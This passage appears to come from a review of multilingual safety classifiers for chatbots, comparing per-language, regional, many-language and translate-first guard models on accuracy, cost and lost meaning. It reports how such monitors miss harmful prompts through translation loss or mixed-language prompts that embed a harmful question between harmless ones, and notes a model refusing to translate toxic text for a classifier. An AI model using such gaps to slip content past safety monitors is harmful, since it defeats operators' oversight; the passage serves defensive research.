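Going from two languages to four raised the scores by 5 and 8 points, while going from four to twelve added only 1.0 and 0.5. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a moderately varied set of languages is enough, and they chose nine for the final model.

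The averages include the languages the model trained on, so they do not measure performance on unseen languages alone, but they still allow a rough inference. Arabic and Japanese would each have had to gain 44 points to produce the first jump on the CultureGuard test by themselves. That is implausible, so languages outside the training set must have improved too.

Increasing the number of training languages from four to twelve added eight of the 17 tested languages to the training set. If scores for the other nine did not change, the average gain for each added language was 1.04 × 17/8 = 2.2 points on the CultureGuard test and 1.0 on PolyGuardPrompts. Training on these languages directly therefore improved results very little.

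All 20 languages are well resourced, and the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, was probably trained on plenty of text in each. Wolof or Konkani could gain far more from direct training, or could gain little because the model can barely process them. The experiment also increased the number of training examples along with the number of languages, so it didn't test the two separately.

The jump at four languages fits the finding reported in *HaloGuard 1.0* that a classifier trained only in English missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. The first two languages in the CultureGuard experiment cover only two scripts, and Arabic and Japanese add more.

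### Translating into English before classifying

The operator can translate each message into English and classify it with the best English classifier available, which requires no labelled data in the target language. If the policy changes, the operator has to retrain only one model.

In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues write that pipelines that translate text before classifying it "always perform better than multilingual classifiers" for most low-resource languages. They cite a narrower study, *Translate, then Detect*, in which Bell and colleagues (2025) tested the approach only on detecting toxic online comments. The tests used ten collections of real, human-labeled comments in 17 languages, from Spanish to Amharic. Bell and colleagues combined several translation systems with toxicity classifiers and measured AUC.

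In 13 of 16 languages, the best translation pipeline outperformed classifiers that had not been trained on data similar to the test data. It outperformed classifiers fine-tuned on such data in only three of seven languages. So translation is a strong choice for an operator with no labelled data, but usually worse than fine-tuning for an operator that has some.

The first comparison is slightly biased towards translation. Bell and colleagues chose the best pipeline for each language after seeing the scores, and there were many more combinations to choose from with translation. For Kannada, for example, they listed only one classifier that reads the language directly. But when they used the same classifier with and without translation, translation still scored better in 12 of 16 cases.

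The review's wording is also misleading about which languages benefit. Translation helped more in languages that have more text and better translation systems. Bell and colleagues warn that the approach could therefore widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages.

They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, used as a translator, often refused to translate toxic text. Fine-tuning it for translation removed every refusal that annotators checked, and AUC rose in 11 of 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones. All of these results are limited because the tests used comments rather than chatbot requests, and the direct classifiers were older encoders rather than current guard models.

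### X-Guard and its translator

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a safety pipeline for 132 languages. A language detector sends English text straight to the safety model and everything else to a translator first. The translator is mBART-50, which could already translate 49 languages into English. They fine-tuned it on a million more examples to cover all 132. The 3-billion-parameter safety model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label.

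X-Guard's accuracy on 500 chatbot replies was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across the 132 languages. The replies were translated into the other languages with Google Translate.

Because the content is the same in every language, translation must account for nearly all of the 27-point loss. Suppose the safety model is right 97.2% of the time on a text that survives translation, and right half the time on one that does not. If *s* is the share that survives, then

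0.972*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) = 0.704,

which gives *s* = 0.43. On this crude estimate, more than half of the texts reached the safety model too damaged to judge.

The translator's scores make that plausible. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. After fine-tuning, the translator averaged 39.7 in the languages it already supported and 19.1 in the new ones. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low safety scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and suspect that adding so many languages with little data made the translator worse overall. They call the system a proof of concept.

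Part of the loss may come from Google's translation of the replies out of English, a step that real users' messages would not go through. But the translator was trained on Google's translations, so real messages with slang and spelling mistakes could be harder for it than the test.

X-Guard did better on messages that mix languages. Each of 100 test prompts had a question in one language between two harmless questions in other languages, and half of the middle questions were harmful. X-Guard translated the pieces one at a time and classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Translating each part separately is an advantage of this approach, though with only 100 prompts, X-Guard's score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

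### When translation is the only choice

The case for translation is strongest when a multilingual model can hardly read the language. Zamir and colleagues consider it infeasible to adapt a language model directly to a language with fewer than about 5 million words of web text. Their example is Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. Leading chat models lost more than half of their accuracy on a knowledge test when the questions were in Inuktitut, and translating the questions into English first recovered 11.5% to 14.6%.

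Zamir and colleagues' success depended on a purpose-built translator, which they trained on parliamentary records, news, children's books and synthetic data. It scored a BLEU of 32.8 from Inuktitut into English, while GPT-5 scored 14.8 even when given five examples. A safety classifier needs only the translation into English, which is the easier direction for this system (it scored 16.3 the other way). But they did not test the translator on harmful prompts, which look little like its training text.

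An operator can calculate how good a translator must be for translation into English to beat a separate classifier. If the English classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts and a direct classifier catches 80%, translation catches more only if more than 0.80/0.95 = 84% of harmful prompts keep their harmful meaning. This assumes that the English classifier misses every prompt whose harmful meaning is lost in translation. Measuring that share takes a few hundred harmful prompts in the language and someone who can read both the originals and the translations.

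### Cost, delay and lost meaning

None of these studies times the four options side by side, but their designs give a rough order.

| Option | Example | Parameters | What runs for each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | BanglaShield | 0.24 billion | An encoder reads the message once |
| Related or neighbouring languages | AfriGuard's encoder | 0.27 billion | An encoder reads the message once |
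| Related or neighbouring languages | IndicGuard | 4 billion | A guard model reads it and writes a short verdict |
| Many languages | CREST-Large | 0.56 billion | An encoder reads the message once |
| Many languages | CultureGuard | 8 billion | A guard model reads it and writes a short verdict |
| Translation first | X-Guard | 3.7 billion | One model writes a translation, then another writes its reasoning and a verdict |

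The type of model affects speed more than the number of languages it covers. A single-language encoder and a universal one take similar time per message. Translating messages first is probably the slowest option, because the safety model can't start until the translation is finished. An operator that uses a commercial translation service also sends its users' messages, including those about suicide or abuse, to another company.

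General models are an alternative to all four, since the best already beat most guard models in African languages. However, they are expensive to use as prompt classifiers. On CultureGuard's own prompt test, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 84.6, while CultureGuard scored 85.2 with 8 billion.

Translation also loses the most local meaning. If a Hokkien insult or a term for a minority is translated into a neutral English word, no English classifier can recover the original meaning. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which translation changed the meaning of harms that depend on several elements of a message, so safety systems missed them. A multilingual classifier receives the original words, but if all its training prompts were translations, the insult may never have appeared in them. A classifier for one language has no advantage in learning such words unless speakers supply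 its data. IndicGuard's separate models were trained on translations, so they could not learn local slang any better than the joint model.

Testing takes about the same amount of work whether each language has its own classifier or several languages share one, because each language needs its own test prompts and, if the classifier outputs a score, its own threshold.

For a language that multilingual models can handle, the cheapest sensible first step is to add the language's own labelled prompts to the training data of a broad or regional classifier. If the result isn't good enough, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the local prompts, as Chu and colleagues did when they turned Llama Guard into TWGuard. With LoRA, the copy is only a small set of extra weights on top of a shared model, so building many classifiers differs less from building one than the two proposals suggest.

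Conflicting rules are a stronger reason to build separate classifiers than differences between languages. If operators in Taiwan and Singapore want different labels for the same Mandarin prompt, a classifier given only the prompt can't satisfy both, however much training data they share. They need separate classifiers, or one that also takes each operator's rules as input.
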